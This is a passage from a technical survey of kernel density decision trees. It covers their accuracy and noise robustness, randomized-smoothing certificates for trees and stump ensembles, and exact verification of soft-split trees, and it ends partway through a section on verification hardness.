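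The six-point example from robust training has class 0 at 1, 2 and 3, and class 1 at 3.2, 5 and 6. With a box kernel of half-width 0.3, a split at 3.1 has an impurity of about 0.198, compared with 0 for the original points and 0.444 when an attacker can move each point by 0.3. The best candidates are 2.9 and 3.3, which both have an impurity of about 0.182. Robust training chose 4.1, which has an impurity of 0.25 with this kernel. The KDDT splits close to the points at 3 and 3.2 because independent noise drawn from the kernels rarely moves both across the threshold. At a threshold of 3.1, the noise would do this one time in nine, while an attacker would do it every time.

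A KDDT still accounts for the distance between classes. Suppose two features both separate the classes perfectly, but the nearest points from opposite classes are 0.02 apart on one and 0.3 apart on the other. CART scores the two features equally. In a KDDT with box kernels of half-width 0.1, the boxes around those points overlap on the first feature but not on the second, so only the second allows a split with zero impurity.

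Training can use a histogram to approximate a Gaussian kernel, which is not piecewise-constant. More bars give a closer approximation but more thresholds to test. The extra thresholds from a box kernel add little training time. Most of the added time comes from points that follow several branches. In a balanced ordinary tree with 1,023 nodes, each training point passes through 10 of them. If the kernels are wide enough, every point can reach all 1,023, so training takes about 100 times as much work. In practice, Good reports, bandwidth has a dramatic effect on training time. Wide kernels also slow down smoothed predictions, because points follow several branches there too. Good and colleagues note that cutting off a Gaussian at six standard deviations instead of three barely changes it but increases the computation needed to use the tree.

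### Smoothing in training and at prediction

A user can fit a tree with kernels and then predict with or without smoothing. Without smoothing, the tree is an ordinary one with hard thresholds, so the exact checks for ordinary trees still apply. In that case, the kernels affect only the choice of splits and the leaf values. The prediction kernel can also differ from the training kernel. For example, a user can train with a histogram and predict with the Gaussian it approximates.

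Smoothing at prediction with a half-width of 0.1 makes the score change gradually as a feature goes from 0.4 to 0.6, instead of jumping at the threshold of 0.5. For a single threshold between two pure leaves, the label still changes at 0.5. Near where thresholds meet, smoothing can also change the label. The example tree labels the point (0.47, 0.27) A, because x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.3. After smoothing, each condition holds with probability 0.65 and both hold with probability 0.65² ≈ 0.42, so the smoothed prediction is B.

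### Accuracy on 12 data sets

Good's comparison of ordinary trees and forests on 12 public data sets also included KDDTs with a box kernel. Good used ten-fold cross-validation, and chose the bandwidth and the amount of pruning by a further ten-fold cross-validation within each training portion. The table shows accuracy without added noise on seven of the data sets, and the average over all 12.

| Data set | Ordinary tree | KDDT, hard predictions | KDDT, smoothed predictions | Ordinary forest | KDDT forest, smoothed |
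|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| Glass | 71.0% | 71.0% | 73.3% | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| Optical digits | 90.8% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Ionosphere | 87.8% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| Letters | 88.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Sonar | 72.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 83.6% | 86.0% |
| Satellite images | 87.4% | 88.7% | 90.6% | 92.0% | 91.7% |
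| Average of 12 | 84.6% | 87.1% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 91.0% |

The smoothed KDDT beat the ordinary tree on every data set. Its average gain of 4.5 percentage points closed most of the gap to an ordinary random forest, though it beat the forest only on iris and tied with it on wine. A bit more than half of the gain appears with hard predictions, so better splits account for part of it, but on the letters data set the whole gain came from smoothing at prediction.

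Forests gained much less, probably because averaging many trees already has some of the same effect. Good reports that a KDDT forest beat the ordinary forest on ten data sets, but this count uses the better of the smoothed and unsmoothed versions each time. The smoothed version alone won on nine. For ExtraTrees forests, which pick their thresholds at random and so lose most of the benefit of choosing them carefully, even the more generous count gives only six wins and three ties.

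In a separate test, Good and colleagues trained soft trees on learned combinations of features and then replaced the soft splits with hard ones. With linear combinations, accuracy stayed the same on four of nine data sets, rose by 0.1 percentage points on one and fell by at most 1.9 points on the other four. On handwritten digits, their largest tree's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 96.0%. Smoothed predictions therefore seem useful but not essential, at least for trees of this kind.

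### Different training samples and wrong labels

To measure how much a tree's predictions depend on the training sample, Good divided each of the 12 data sets in half and drew 100 bootstrap samples from the training half. A bootstrap sample is drawn with replacement and is the same size as the data it comes from, so some points appear several times and others not at all. Good trained an ordinary tree and KDDTs with various bandwidths on each sample, then measured how much the 100 predicted scores for each test input varied.

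As the bandwidth increased, the average variance fell relative to that of ordinary trees, and it fell further with smoothed predictions. This is evidence that KDDTs depend less on which training points are in the sample. It does not show that a fixed tree withstands changes to its inputs. Low variance also does not by itself make a model good, because a tree with no splits can have very little variance.

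The accuracy gain may not come mainly from lower variance. Olaru (2003) found that fuzzy trees, an earlier kind of soft tree, reduced variance less than methods that combine many trees. When a fuzzy tree was more accurate than such a method, the reason was lower bias (a smaller systematic error). Olaru's trees did not use Good's kernels, so this explanation may not apply to KDDTs.

Good also randomly mislabelled up to 30% of the training points and tested on correctly labelled data. KDDTs beat ordinary trees throughout, and their accuracy nearly always fell less as the share of wrong labels grew. On both sets of handwritten digits and on the letters, the wrong labels hardly affected KDDTs. A kernel can help because it spreads correctly labelled neighbours into the area around a mislabelled point, so the tree gains less by making a small leaf for that point.

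### Adding noise to the features

For the main test of feature noise, Good rescaled every feature in the 12 data sets to a standard deviation of 1 and then added random noise. The noise was either uniform, with a radius from 0 to 1, or Gaussian, with a standard deviation from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The strongest Gaussian noise varied as much as the feature itself. Good combined each noise level with bandwidths over the same range and measured accuracy on a 20% test portion that had the same kind of noise.

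KDDTs were more accurate than ordinary trees on every data set and at every noise level, and smoothed KDDTs were more accurate than unsmoothed ones. On most data sets, the gap between KDDTs and ordinary trees widened as the noise increased.

The best bandwidth rose roughly linearly with the noise level on most data sets and hardly changed on the rest. The choice of bandwidth mattered more when there was more noise. In a smaller number of trials, Gaussian kernels gave nearly the same accuracy as box kernels for both kinds of noise, so the kernel doesn't have to match the exact distribution of the errors.

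These results cover noise present in both training and use. They don't show how a KDDT trained on clean measurements would perform if a sensor later became less accurate. Good identified the best bandwidths by their test accuracy, which a user can't do before deployment. The experiments also come from the group that developed KDDTs, so independent replication would be valuable.

### When the noise is known

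If the training data are clean and the noise at deployment has a known distribution, one can set the kernel equal to that distribution. The smoothed risk then equals the average loss on the training points under that noise. For an engineer with a sensor specification, this is a more direct objective than worst-case training. Good suggests giving each feature its own bandwidth, large for one that is mostly noise and small for a precise one.

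Matching the kernel to the noise is harder to justify if the training data already contain the noise, as in Good's experiments, because the kernel then blurs values that are already blurred. With unlimited data, ordinary training would learn from the noisy distribution without a kernel, so the kernel's benefit comes from making a limited sample less misleading. The best bandwidth can therefore be larger or smaller than the noise level, even if the two are linearly related. The noise level is a good starting point, but several bandwidths are still worth comparing on held-out data.

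The input that reaches the tree already contains an error, and smoothing at prediction averages over values near it. Smoothing also assumes that the errors are symmetric and that all nearby true values are about equally common. If so, the kernel describes where the true value might be. Near a sharp peak in the data, some of those values are much more plausible than others, and the kernel does not account for this.

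The most important restriction is that the KDDT treats errors in different features as independent. Suppose both features of the point (0.47, 0.27) come from one badly calibrated instrument and share the same error, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Both then stay within the A box whenever the error is at most 0.03, which happens 65% of the time. The KDDT multiplies the two probabilities, gets 42%, and predicts B. A kernel with correlated features would fix this, but the membership would no longer be a simple product, and calculating it for every leaf box would take much more computation.

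### When the noise is unknown

When there is no information about the noise, Good recommends using a simple symmetric kernel and choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation, trying values between about 0.01 and 1 for features with a standard deviation of 1. A bandwidth that is too small gives a result close to an ordinary tree, while one that is too large smooths out real differences between the classes.

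Choosing the bandwidth by minimizing training loss would shrink it to zero, because widening the kernels never reduces the impurity. Standard bandwidth rules for density estimation don't work well either. Silverman's rule of thumb can provide a starting point but rarely gives the best accuracy. Choosing the bandwidth that maximizes the likelihood of held-out points under the density estimate works very well with few features, but gives bandwidths that are far too large with even a moderate number. This happens because density estimation has to cover the whole space, while each path through a tree uses only some of the features. Dividing the bandwidth by the square root of the number of features helps only sometimes.

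Cross-validation usually selects one bandwidth for all the rescaled features, because trying ten values for each of 16 features would mean testing 10¹⁶ combinations. Good also tried choosing each feature's bandwidth separately by likelihood, which is much faster and sometimes beats cross-validation, but is less reliable. When the features are learned, Good and colleagues instead keep the kernel fixed and let training rescale each feature, with a penalty on large weights. Stretching a feature has the same effect as narrowing its kernel, so the loss favours narrow kernels and the penalty favours wide ones. This worked better than a fixed effective bandwidth, though the strength of the penalty must still be chosen.

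A bandwidth chosen by cross-validation reflects everything that makes a tree overfit, including a small sample or wrong labels, so it isn't an estimate of feature noise alone. It also accounts only for noise present in the validation data, so if that data is clean and errors appear later, the chosen kernel may be much too narrow. Good average accuracy under the kernel does not limit the damage from an unfavourable change to the features within a given radius. Certificates for smoothed predictions can provide such limits, but only for a suitable choice of kernel and norm.

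## Robustness certificates from smoothed trees

Averaging a prediction over random noise limits how quickly it can change as the input moves, which makes certificates possible. Randomized smoothing applies this to any classifier by adding random noise to many copies of an input and predicting the class that the classifier chooses most often. If it chooses one class for 90% of the noisy copies, a small enough shift of the input changes the distribution of the copies only slightly, so it must still choose that class for more than half of them.

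The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whose predictions can differ from those of the original classifier, as they do at the point (0.47, 0.27) in the earlier KDDT example.

### From winning probability to radius

Suppose there are two classes, and the original classifier predicts the winning class with probability p when noise is added to the input. The certificate is the largest shift of the input that keeps this probability above 0.5 for every classifier with the same p.

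Uniform noise of half-width λ fills a box with sides of length 2λ. Moving feature i by δ_i moves the box by the same amount, which leaves at most |δ_i|/(2λ) of the old box outside the new one. Over all the features, at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the probability is lost. In the worst case, the winning class held all of the lost region and gains nothing in the new one. Its probability is then still at least p − ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), which gives the L1 certificate

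R₁ = 2λ(p − 0.5)

For p = 0.9 and λ = 2, this is 1.6.

Gaussian noise has no edges, so the L2 certificate needs another argument. Fix a shift of length r. The worst arrangement gives the winning class the points that become least likely after the shift, relative to how likely they were before. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests that *UniCR* (2022) sets out in the form used for smoothing. If t is a point's distance from the input along the direction of the shift, the ratio of its new density to its old one is

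exp( (r·t − r²/2) / σ² )

This rises with t, so in the worst case the winning class holds every point with t below some cutoff. For this region to have probability p, the cutoff must be σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. After the shift, the region's probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 0.5 as long as r is less than

R₂ = σΦ⁻¹(p)

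For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the certified L2 radius is 0.32. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no larger L2 radius can be certified if p is the only thing known about the classifier.

Both formulas are exact for a tree with one split and a different label on each side. Suppose the input is a distance d from the threshold. Under Gaussian noise, p = Φ(d/σ), so R₂ = d. Under uniform noise, p = 0.5 + d/(2λ) if d is at most λ, so R₁ = d. If d is larger, p = 1 and R₁ = λ, the half-width of the noise, which is the largest L1 certificate this method can give.

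With more splits, the certified radius can be too small. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the bound depends on the model only through its smoothed value. Two models with p = 0.9 get the same radius even if an attacker needs a much larger change to fool one of them.

For Gaussian noise, Good also gives a larger certificate that uses the gradient of p. The worst arrangement above has the steepest gradient possible for its value of p. If the real gradient is less steep, that arrangement is impossible, and the worst case becomes a slab between two parallel planes:

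p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ)

where the length of the gradient determines a. When p = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and the gradient is zero, the radius rises from 0.32 to 0.41.

Smoothing is much less useful for certifying robustness to L∞ changes. Changing all 784 pixels of an image by s is a change of L2 length 28s, so an L2 certificate of 0.32 guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes of up to about 0.011. If a tree uses only ten pixels, the same certificate covers L∞ changes of up to 0.10.

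### Exact averages instead of samples

For most models, nobody can calculate p exactly. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the usual procedure of drawing random samples and calculating a confidence interval for p. The resulting certificate holds only with high probability, and its size is limited because p could be slightly below 1 even if all the samples agree. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on p is about 0.99993, so the L2 certificate cannot exceed 3.8σ.

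A single tree allows an exact calculation, because p is the sum of the input's memberships in the leaf boxes with the winning label.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, extend exact smoothing to ensembles of stumps. To measure the loss from sampling, they certified the same stumps exactly and by sampling, on handwritten 1s and 5s. The noise had λ = 4 for L1 and σ = 0.5 for L2. The last column follows from the confidence limit.

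| Samples per image | Average certified radius, L1 | Average certified radius, L2 | Largest possible L2 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.809 | 0.680 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.337 | 1.102 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.430 | 1.403 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.456 | 1.627 | 1.91 |
| Exact calculation | 3.467 | 2.161 | no limit from sampling |

Estimating p by sampling reduces the certified radius only slightly under L1, where the radius is a linear function of p, but much more under L2. The exact method certified 5.9% of the images as correct at an L2 radius of 3.5. That radius requires p to be within about 10⁻¹² of 1, which no practical number of samples could establish. The exact calculation took less than a millisecond per image.

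### Adding up the stumps

In these ensembles, every stump outputs a score between 0 and 1, and all stumps have the same weight. The ensemble predicts class 1 if the average score exceeds 0.5. Horváth and colleagues calculate the probability of that prediction under noise, so they smooth the ensemble's final label. Averaging the scores over the noise would give a different result.

As before, the stumps that test the same feature combine into one step function. Independent noise makes the outputs of these step functions independent too, so the distribution of their total can be built up one feature at a time. Let P_i(t) be the probability that the first i features contribute a total of t. Then

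P_i(t) = Σ_j q_ij · P_(i−1)(t − g_ij)

where q_ij is the probability that noise puts feature i in interval j, and g_ij is the score there. The number of possible totals could grow exponentially, so the method rounds each stump's scores to a grid of 100 steps before it builds the ensemble. The calculation is exact for the rounded model. Certifying about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps took around 1.2 seconds.

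Take the first three-stump example, where the stumps vote B when x1 exceeds 0.5, when x1 exceeds 0.6 and when x2 exceeds 0.4. The input is (0.45, 0.2) and the Gaussian noise has σ = 0.1. The stumps on x1 give no B votes with probability 0.691, one with probability 0.242 and two with probability 0.067. The stump on x2 votes B with probability 0.023. Combining these gives:

| B votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
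|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.676 | 0.252 | 0.071 | 0.002 |

A wins if B gets at most one vote, so p = 0.928 and the L2 certificate is about 0.146. The original ensemble's prediction changes at an L2 distance of 0.15.

### Training for the noise

Horváth and colleagues train one stump per feature. As in a KDDT, noise divides each training point between the two sides of a split. For each stump, they choose the threshold with approximately the lowest entropy and set each leaf's score to the weighted share of its training points in class 1. With the best threshold, these scores maximize the expected log-likelihood of the labels under the noise. They leave stumps with high entropy out of the ensemble.

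Ordinary training can produce models that are very inaccurate once smoothed. On breast-cancer data with σ = 1, stumps trained on clean data had a smoothed accuracy of 26.3%. Training on random noisy copies raised this to 99.3%, and using the exact noise distribution raised it to 100%. At an L2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 25.5% with clean data, 75.2% with noisy copies and 86.1% with the exact distribution.

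A classifier can have a large average certified radius even when its accuracy is poor. On handwritten 2s and 6s with σ = 4, stumps trained on clean data had an average certified radius of 12.2, but their accuracy was 51.9% at every radius shown up to 3.5, as would be expected if they always predicted the same class. Stumps trained with the exact noise had 95.1% accuracy and an average certified radius of 1.65. Because a constant prediction is perfectly robust, average certified radius should be reported together with certified accuracy.

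Two boosting methods train for certified robustness at a chosen radius. One calculates the score that each training point is guaranteed to keep at that radius and fits the next stump to the remaining error. The other trains 20 stump ensembles one after another, giving more weight to training points that the latest ensemble could not certify. Its prediction is a weighted vote of the 20 ensembles, certified up to the largest radius at which the ensembles certified for the winning class hold more than half of the total weight.

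Boosting raised certified accuracy from 94.1% to 98.1% on 1s and 5s at an L1 radius of 1, and from 75.2% to 82.5% on breast-cancer data at an L2 radius of 0.7. On 2s and 6s at an L2 radius of 0.8, certified accuracy was 89.6% with or without it. The best earlier result there was 23.0%, from *On lp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (2020). That paper used different models as well as a different proof, so the gain over that result does not come from smoothing the same ensemble.

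Wider noise can increase an L1 certificate with little loss of accuracy. On 1s and 5s, raising λ from 0.5 to 8 increased the average certified radius from 0.48 to 6.47, and accuracy rose slightly, from 96.3% to 97.0%. At λ = 16, accuracy fell to 90.4%. Under L2, the average certified radius peaked at σ = 0.5 and then declined.

Horváth and colleagues found that training under wide uniform noise often places thresholds outside the range of the data. With λ = 2, every threshold on the 2-or-6 data was below −1 or above 1.9, although the pixels run from 0 to 1. If the threshold is 2, for example, noise never pushes a black pixel (0) above it but pushes a white pixel (1) above it 25% of the time. The smoothed stump can therefore distinguish black from white, even though the original stump gives the same answer for both. Such a model loses its accuracy as well as its certificate if smoothing is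 turned off after training.

### Changing categories and measurements together

Tabular data often combine numerical measurements with categories such as marital status, for which adding Gaussian noise makes no sense. Horváth and colleagues give a certificate for joint changes, with an L1 or L2 limit on the numerical features and an L0 limit on the categorical ones:

1. Calculate the score distribution under noise in the numerical features, keeping the categories fixed.
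2. For each categorical feature, find the replacement value that does the most damage to the score.
3. Add up the largest of these effects, as many as the L0 limit allows.
4. Shift the score distribution by this total, recalculate p, and use the usual formula for the numerical radius.

The scores of separate features add up, so this accounts exactly for the worst categorical change. The table shows balanced certified accuracy, the average of the certified accuracies for the two classes. The L2 radius is 0.75, with each numerical feature rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

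| Data set | Numerical features only | Both, no category changed | Both, one changed | Both, two changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 27.4% | 63.3% | 47.4% | 29.3% |
| Credit | 17.7% | 59.7% | 38.3% | 19.2% |

The models that used both numerical and categorical features were more robust, even when an attacker could also change two categories. Numerical changes cannot affect the categorical part of the score, so that part helps keep the prediction from changing.

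The training procedure limits each category's influence by giving it a score of either 0.375 or 0.625, depending on the majority label among its training points. More extreme scores would increase that influence, but would also let an attacker do more damage by changing the categories.

### Certificates for a KDDT

The method also works for a single tree of any depth and for ensembles in which no two trees share a feature. Horváth and colleagues had no training algorithm for deeper trees, so Good uses KDDTs to train them.

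For the input (0.45, 0.2), the three-leaf tree has p = 0.556 with a box kernel of half-width 0.15. This gives an L1 certificate of 0.017, while the smallest change that flips the smoothed prediction is 0.02. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 0.05, p is 0.822 and the L2 certificate is 0.046, while the true minimum is about 0.048. The L2 formula assumes a full Gaussian at prediction time, even if training used a histogram to approximate it.

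The leaves in this tree are pure. When leaves contain mixed labels, Good recommends replacing each leaf's class probabilities with an indicator, which is 1 for the most common class and 0 for the others. The smoothed prediction then equals the probability that the hard tree predicts each class, so uncertainty within a leaf no longer counts as sensitivity to noise.

Suppose 95% of an input's kernel lies in a leaf where 70% of the training points are A, and the other 5% lies in a pure B leaf. Averaging the leaf probabilities gives A a score of 0.665 and an L2 certificate of 0.43σ. Using indicators instead raises the score to 0.95 and the certificate to 1.64σ. Certificates from averaged leaf probabilities are still valid, but Good reports that indicators give larger ones and have little effect on ordinary accuracy.

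Replacing each leaf's class probabilities with an indicator of its majority class can occasionally change the predicted class. If 40% of the kernel lies in a pure A leaf and 60% in a leaf that is 55% B and 45% A, averaging the probabilities gives 67% for A and 33% for B, while averaging the indicators gives 40% for A and 60% for B.

### Why forests get weaker certificates

Averaging the trees' scores can give a small certificate even when no change to the input can overturn the majority, as in the earlier example of constant classifiers. If three trees always predict A and two always predict B, the average gives p = 0.6, which certifies a radius of only 0.063 under L2 with σ = 0.25, and 0.4 under L1 with λ = 2. This fixed 3–2 vote has the same average as five trees that each predict A 60% of the time.

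The three-stump example has the same problem. Averaging the stumps' votes over the noise gives A a score of 0.867 and an L2 certificate of 0.111, while smoothing the majority vote gives a certificate of 0.146.

Smoothing the vote of a general forest would solve this, but it is NP-hard. The ensemble that encodes a 3-SAT problem helps explain why. If every feature sits exactly at its threshold and the added noise is symmetric and independent, every true-or-false assignment has the same positive probability. The ensemble then has some chance of predicting the positive class if and only if a solution exists, so calculating that chance exactly would solve the 3-SAT problem. Stump ensembles avoid this difficulty because no stump combines two features and the rounded scores can add up to only a limited number of totals.

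Good instead proposes a tree-by-tree bound. For Gaussian smoothing, if tree i gives the winning class probability p_i, the average after a shift of length r is at least

(1/n) Σ_i Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i) − r/σ)

A binary search finds the largest r at which this value is still above 0.5. For the five constant trees, the value stays at 0.6 at every radius, so the bound correctly gives an infinite certificate. If three trees have probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.3, the bound raises the certificate from 0.61σ to 1.12σ. Good found that, without gradients, the method improved most certificates. The gains were potentially large on image data and smaller on tabular data.

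The bound has several weaknesses:

- It gives no improvement if all the trees have the same probability.
- It rarely helps with box kernels, because the L1 bound is linear in p. The only gain comes from the fact that a tree's probability cannot fall below zero. For the five constant trees with λ = 2, this raises the L1 certificate from 0.4 to 0.67, which is still finite.
- It ignores the direction of each tree's gradient. If two trees have equally steep gradients in opposite directions, their average has a gradient of zero. The gradient formula can use this for the averaged score but not for each tree separately.
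- It can never certify an ensemble at a larger radius than its most robust tree, even if an attacker has to change different features to fool different trees.

To see the last problem, suppose three stumps test different features and the input is 0.1 from each threshold. With σ = 0.1, the tree-by-tree bound certifies an L2 radius of 0.1, although the input must move about 0.17 to flip the averaged prediction. Applying the gradient formula to the averaged score raises the certificate only to about 0.11. Both bounds are valid, so one can calculate both and keep the larger. Good recommends using the tree-by-tree bound as a supplement.

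### The thesis comparison on five data sets

Good compared ordinary trees, KDDTs and KDDT forests with the smoothed stumps of Horváth and colleagues. The noise was uniform for L1, with λ = 2 for breast cancer, 0.28 for diabetes and 4 for the image data sets, including the one of shoes. It was Gaussian for L2, with σ = 0.15 for diabetes and 0.25 for the other data sets.

The first table shows the average certified radius.

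| Norm | Data set | Ordinary tree | KDDT | KDDT forest | Smoothed stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Breast cancer | 0.255 | 1.601 | 1.596 | 1.396 |
| L1 | Diabetes | 0.079 | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.153 |
| L1 | Digits, 1 or 5 | 0.066 | 3.632 | 3.532 | 3.425 |
| L1 | Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.152 | 3.032 | 2.888 | 3.243 |
| L1 | Shoes | 0.057 | 2.517 | 2.447 | 2.731 |
| L2 | Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.631 | 0.610 | 0.653 |
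| L2 | Diabetes | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.124 |
| L2 | Digits, 1 or 5 | 0.066 | 0.691 | 0.664 | 1.720 |
| L2 | Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.088 | 0.664 | 0.594 | 1.613 |
| L2 | Shoes | 0.047 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 1.334 |

In the second table, each cell gives accuracy without an attack, followed by certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25.

| Norm | Data set | Ordinary tree | KDDT | KDDT forest | Smoothed stumps |
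|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Breast cancer | 94.2%, 20.4% | 100%, 98.5% | 100%, 98.5% | 95.2%, 92.1% |
| L1 | Diabetes | 77.9%, 4.5% | 74.0%, 33.8% | 73.4%, 29.2% | 73.7%, 30.1% |
| L1 | Digits, 1 or 5 | 98.9%, 0% | 98.7%, 98.6% | 98.4%, 97.9% | 96.2%, 95.4% |
| L1 | Digits, 2 or 6 | 98.2%, 17.8% | 97.5%, 97.0% | 96.6%, 96.1% | 95.7%, 95.1% |
| L1 | Shoes | 95.2%, 0.4% | 89.5%, 88.2% | 87.4%, 85.8% | 84.4%, 83.1% |
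| L2 | Breast cancer | 94.2%, 18.2% | 100%, 95.6% | 100%, 96.4% | 93.3%, 87.3% |
| L2 | Diabetes | 77.9%, 0.6% | 73.4%, 27.9% | 74.0%, 27.9% | 72.7%, 15.6% |
| L2 | Digits, 1 or 5 | 98.8%, 0% | 99.6%, 98.7% | 99.5%, 98.9% | 95.3%, 94.0% |
| L2 | Digits, 2 or 6 | 98.0%, 1.2% | 98.8%, 97.3% | 99.4%, 97.7% | 95.5%, 93.9% |
| L2 | Shoes | 95.0%, 0.1% | 94.4%, 86.2% | 94.0%, 84.0% | 85.0%, 81.5% |

KDDTs were far more robust than ordinary trees in every test. They also had higher certified accuracy than the stumps at a radius of 0.25, but not at larger L2 radii. On 1s and 5s, KDDTs certified 95.0% of the images at an L2 radius of 0.5 but only 0.3% at a radius of 1, where the stumps certified 87.9%.

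Good attributes this drop partly to training with a truncated Gaussian. At σ = 0.25, an L2 certificate of 1 requires p to be at least 0.99997, so the tails matter. If the kernel is truncated at three standard deviations, for example, keeping a threshold more than 0.75 from a training point brings no extra benefit during training. Another likely reason is that a large change to only a few pixels may fool a single tree, while fooling hundreds of stumps usually requires changing many pixels. Good suggests using a wider kernel to get larger certificates.

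Forests added little, and their average certified radius was smaller than that of single KDDTs in all ten tests. Averaging the forests' scores weakens their certificates, so the smaller radius does not show that the forests were less robust.

Robustness sometimes reduced ordinary accuracy. The KDDT was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary tree on shoes under L1, and about four points less accurate on diabetes under both norms. But the KDDT trained for L2 was slightly more accurate than the ordinary tree on both pairs of digits.

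The KDDT and stump results are not directly comparable. Good copied the stump results from the earlier paper, which averaged them over five train-test splits, while the thesis's own breast-cancer percentages match a single test set of 137 inputs. At an L1 radius of 1 on the breast-cancer data, the thesis reports 81.0% certified accuracy for the KDDT and 72.8% for stumps. But Horváth and colleagues used a single split for their main results, also with 137 test inputs, and on that split their stumps also certified 81.0%.

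The noise levels also differ for at least one data set, breast cancer, where the copied L2 results come from stumps with σ = 4 but the thesis lists σ = 0.25. The thesis leaves out the boosted stumps, which at an L1 radius of 1 certified 83.9% on breast cancer and 98.1% on 1s and 5s, compared with 81.0% and 97.5% for KDDTs.

Good omitted ordinary random forests because they are hard to verify under L1 and L2. The results therefore cannot show how much robustness a forest gains from smoothing, or whether a KDDT is more robust than the ordinary forest a practitioner would otherwise use.

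## Exact verification of trees with soft splits

The certificates for smoothed KDDTs are fast, but they can understate r*, and they cover only changes around one input. Good also developed an exact verifier for other soft trees, published in the journal article *Verification of Fuzzy Decision Trees* (2023). It checks whether a weighted sum of the tree's outputs stays below a limit everywhere in a chosen region. For robustness, the sum is another class's score minus the predicted class's score, the limit is zero, and the region contains every input within the radius. The region must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. L1, L2 and L∞ balls are all convex.

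### Why soft splits need their own method

An input to an ordinary tree reaches one leaf, so the method of Chen and colleagues can check a single tree in linear time. An input to a soft tree can reach every leaf. If s(x) is a node's splitting value, the share of the input that it sends right, then the node's output is

f(x) = (1 − s(x)) · f_left(x) + s(x) · f_right(x)

The outputs of the two subtrees contain splitting values of their own, so the prediction multiplies one splitting value per level along each path.

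With piecewise-linear splits, a tree's output is a piecewise polynomial whose degree can be as high as the tree's depth. For example, a tree with one feature, x, between 0 and 1, can have two splits that both have s(x) = x. The root's left branch is a leaf with the value 0, and its right branch leads to the second split, whose left leaf is 1 and right leaf is 0. Each splitting value is a straight line, but the output is x(1 − x), a parabola.

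This rules out some standard tools. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to ordinary tree ensembles, where it always terminates because the problem involves only linear arithmetic. Soft trees require polynomials, or exponentials if the splits are sigmoids. Many neural-network verifiers bound each part of the network with straight lines, but multiplying two such bounds gives a curve. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) likewise had to develop new bounds for networks that compute polynomials.

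### Bounding the output and cutting the region

Good's algorithm covers trees in which the splitting value at node i is σ(a_i · x + b_i). The weights a_i can select one feature or combine several, and σ can be any function that never decreases. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each node, find the lowest and highest values of a_i · x + b_i in the region, and apply σ to get the range of the splitting value.
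2. Work from the leaves to the root. At each node, combine the children's lower bounds using the lowest splitting value and then the highest, and keep the smaller result. Do the same with the upper bounds and keep the larger result.
3. Stop if the root's bounds settle the question.
4. Otherwise, find the node that contributes most to the gap between the root's bounds. Cut the region where that node's splitting value is halfway between its lowest and highest values.
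5. Bound both parts, and repeat from step 3 with whichever remaining region has the highest upper bound.

Step 2 needs only the two extreme splitting values because, for fixed child outputs, the node's output changes linearly with s.

In a tree with two leaves, 0 on the left and 1 on the right, the output equals the splitting value. If that value ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 in the region, the output has the same bounds. These bounds don't settle whether the output is always at most 0.6, so the algorithm cuts the region at a splitting value of 0.5. The bounds are now 0.2 to 0.5 in one part, which is safe, and 0.5 to 0.8 in the other. The algorithm cuts the second part again at 0.65, which leaves a part where the output is always at least 0.65. Every input there is a counterexample, so the output is not always at most 0.6.

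The bounds are exact for a single split but looser for the parabola tree. If x ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the second split's output also ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and the root's upper bound is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Reaching that bound would require x to be 0.8 at one split and 0.2 at the other, and the true maximum is only 0.25. Cutting the interval at x = 0.5 lowers the upper bound to 0.4, and cutting each half in half lowers it to 0.325.

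To choose which node to cut at, Good calculates how far the bounds move between each node's lowest and highest splitting values, and weights this by roughly the share of the input that reaches the node. The nodes' contributions add up to the gap at the root. In the parabola tree, the gap is 0.60 and each split contributes 0.30. Good proves that cutting at the largest contributor is best when the cut narrows only that node's range.

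Starting with the region with the highest upper bound saves work because proving the property requires lowering that bound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a simpler approach for neural networks, which halves regions in the order they were created.

Step 1 takes most of the running time because each new region requires solving many small optimization problems. To reduce this time, Good rounds splitting values below 0.01 to 0 and those above 0.99 to 1, then removes branches that receive no weight. The rounding changes the tree slightly, so the proof applies to the rounded tree, which is the version to deploy.

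### Two sources of difficulty

Good proves that verifying a single soft tree is NP-complete, and gives two separate reasons.

One difficulty in verifying soft trees exactly is the number of combinations. A node that always gives each branch a weight of one half averages its two subtrees, so a single soft tree can contain a whole ensemble, including one that encodes a 3-SAT problem.

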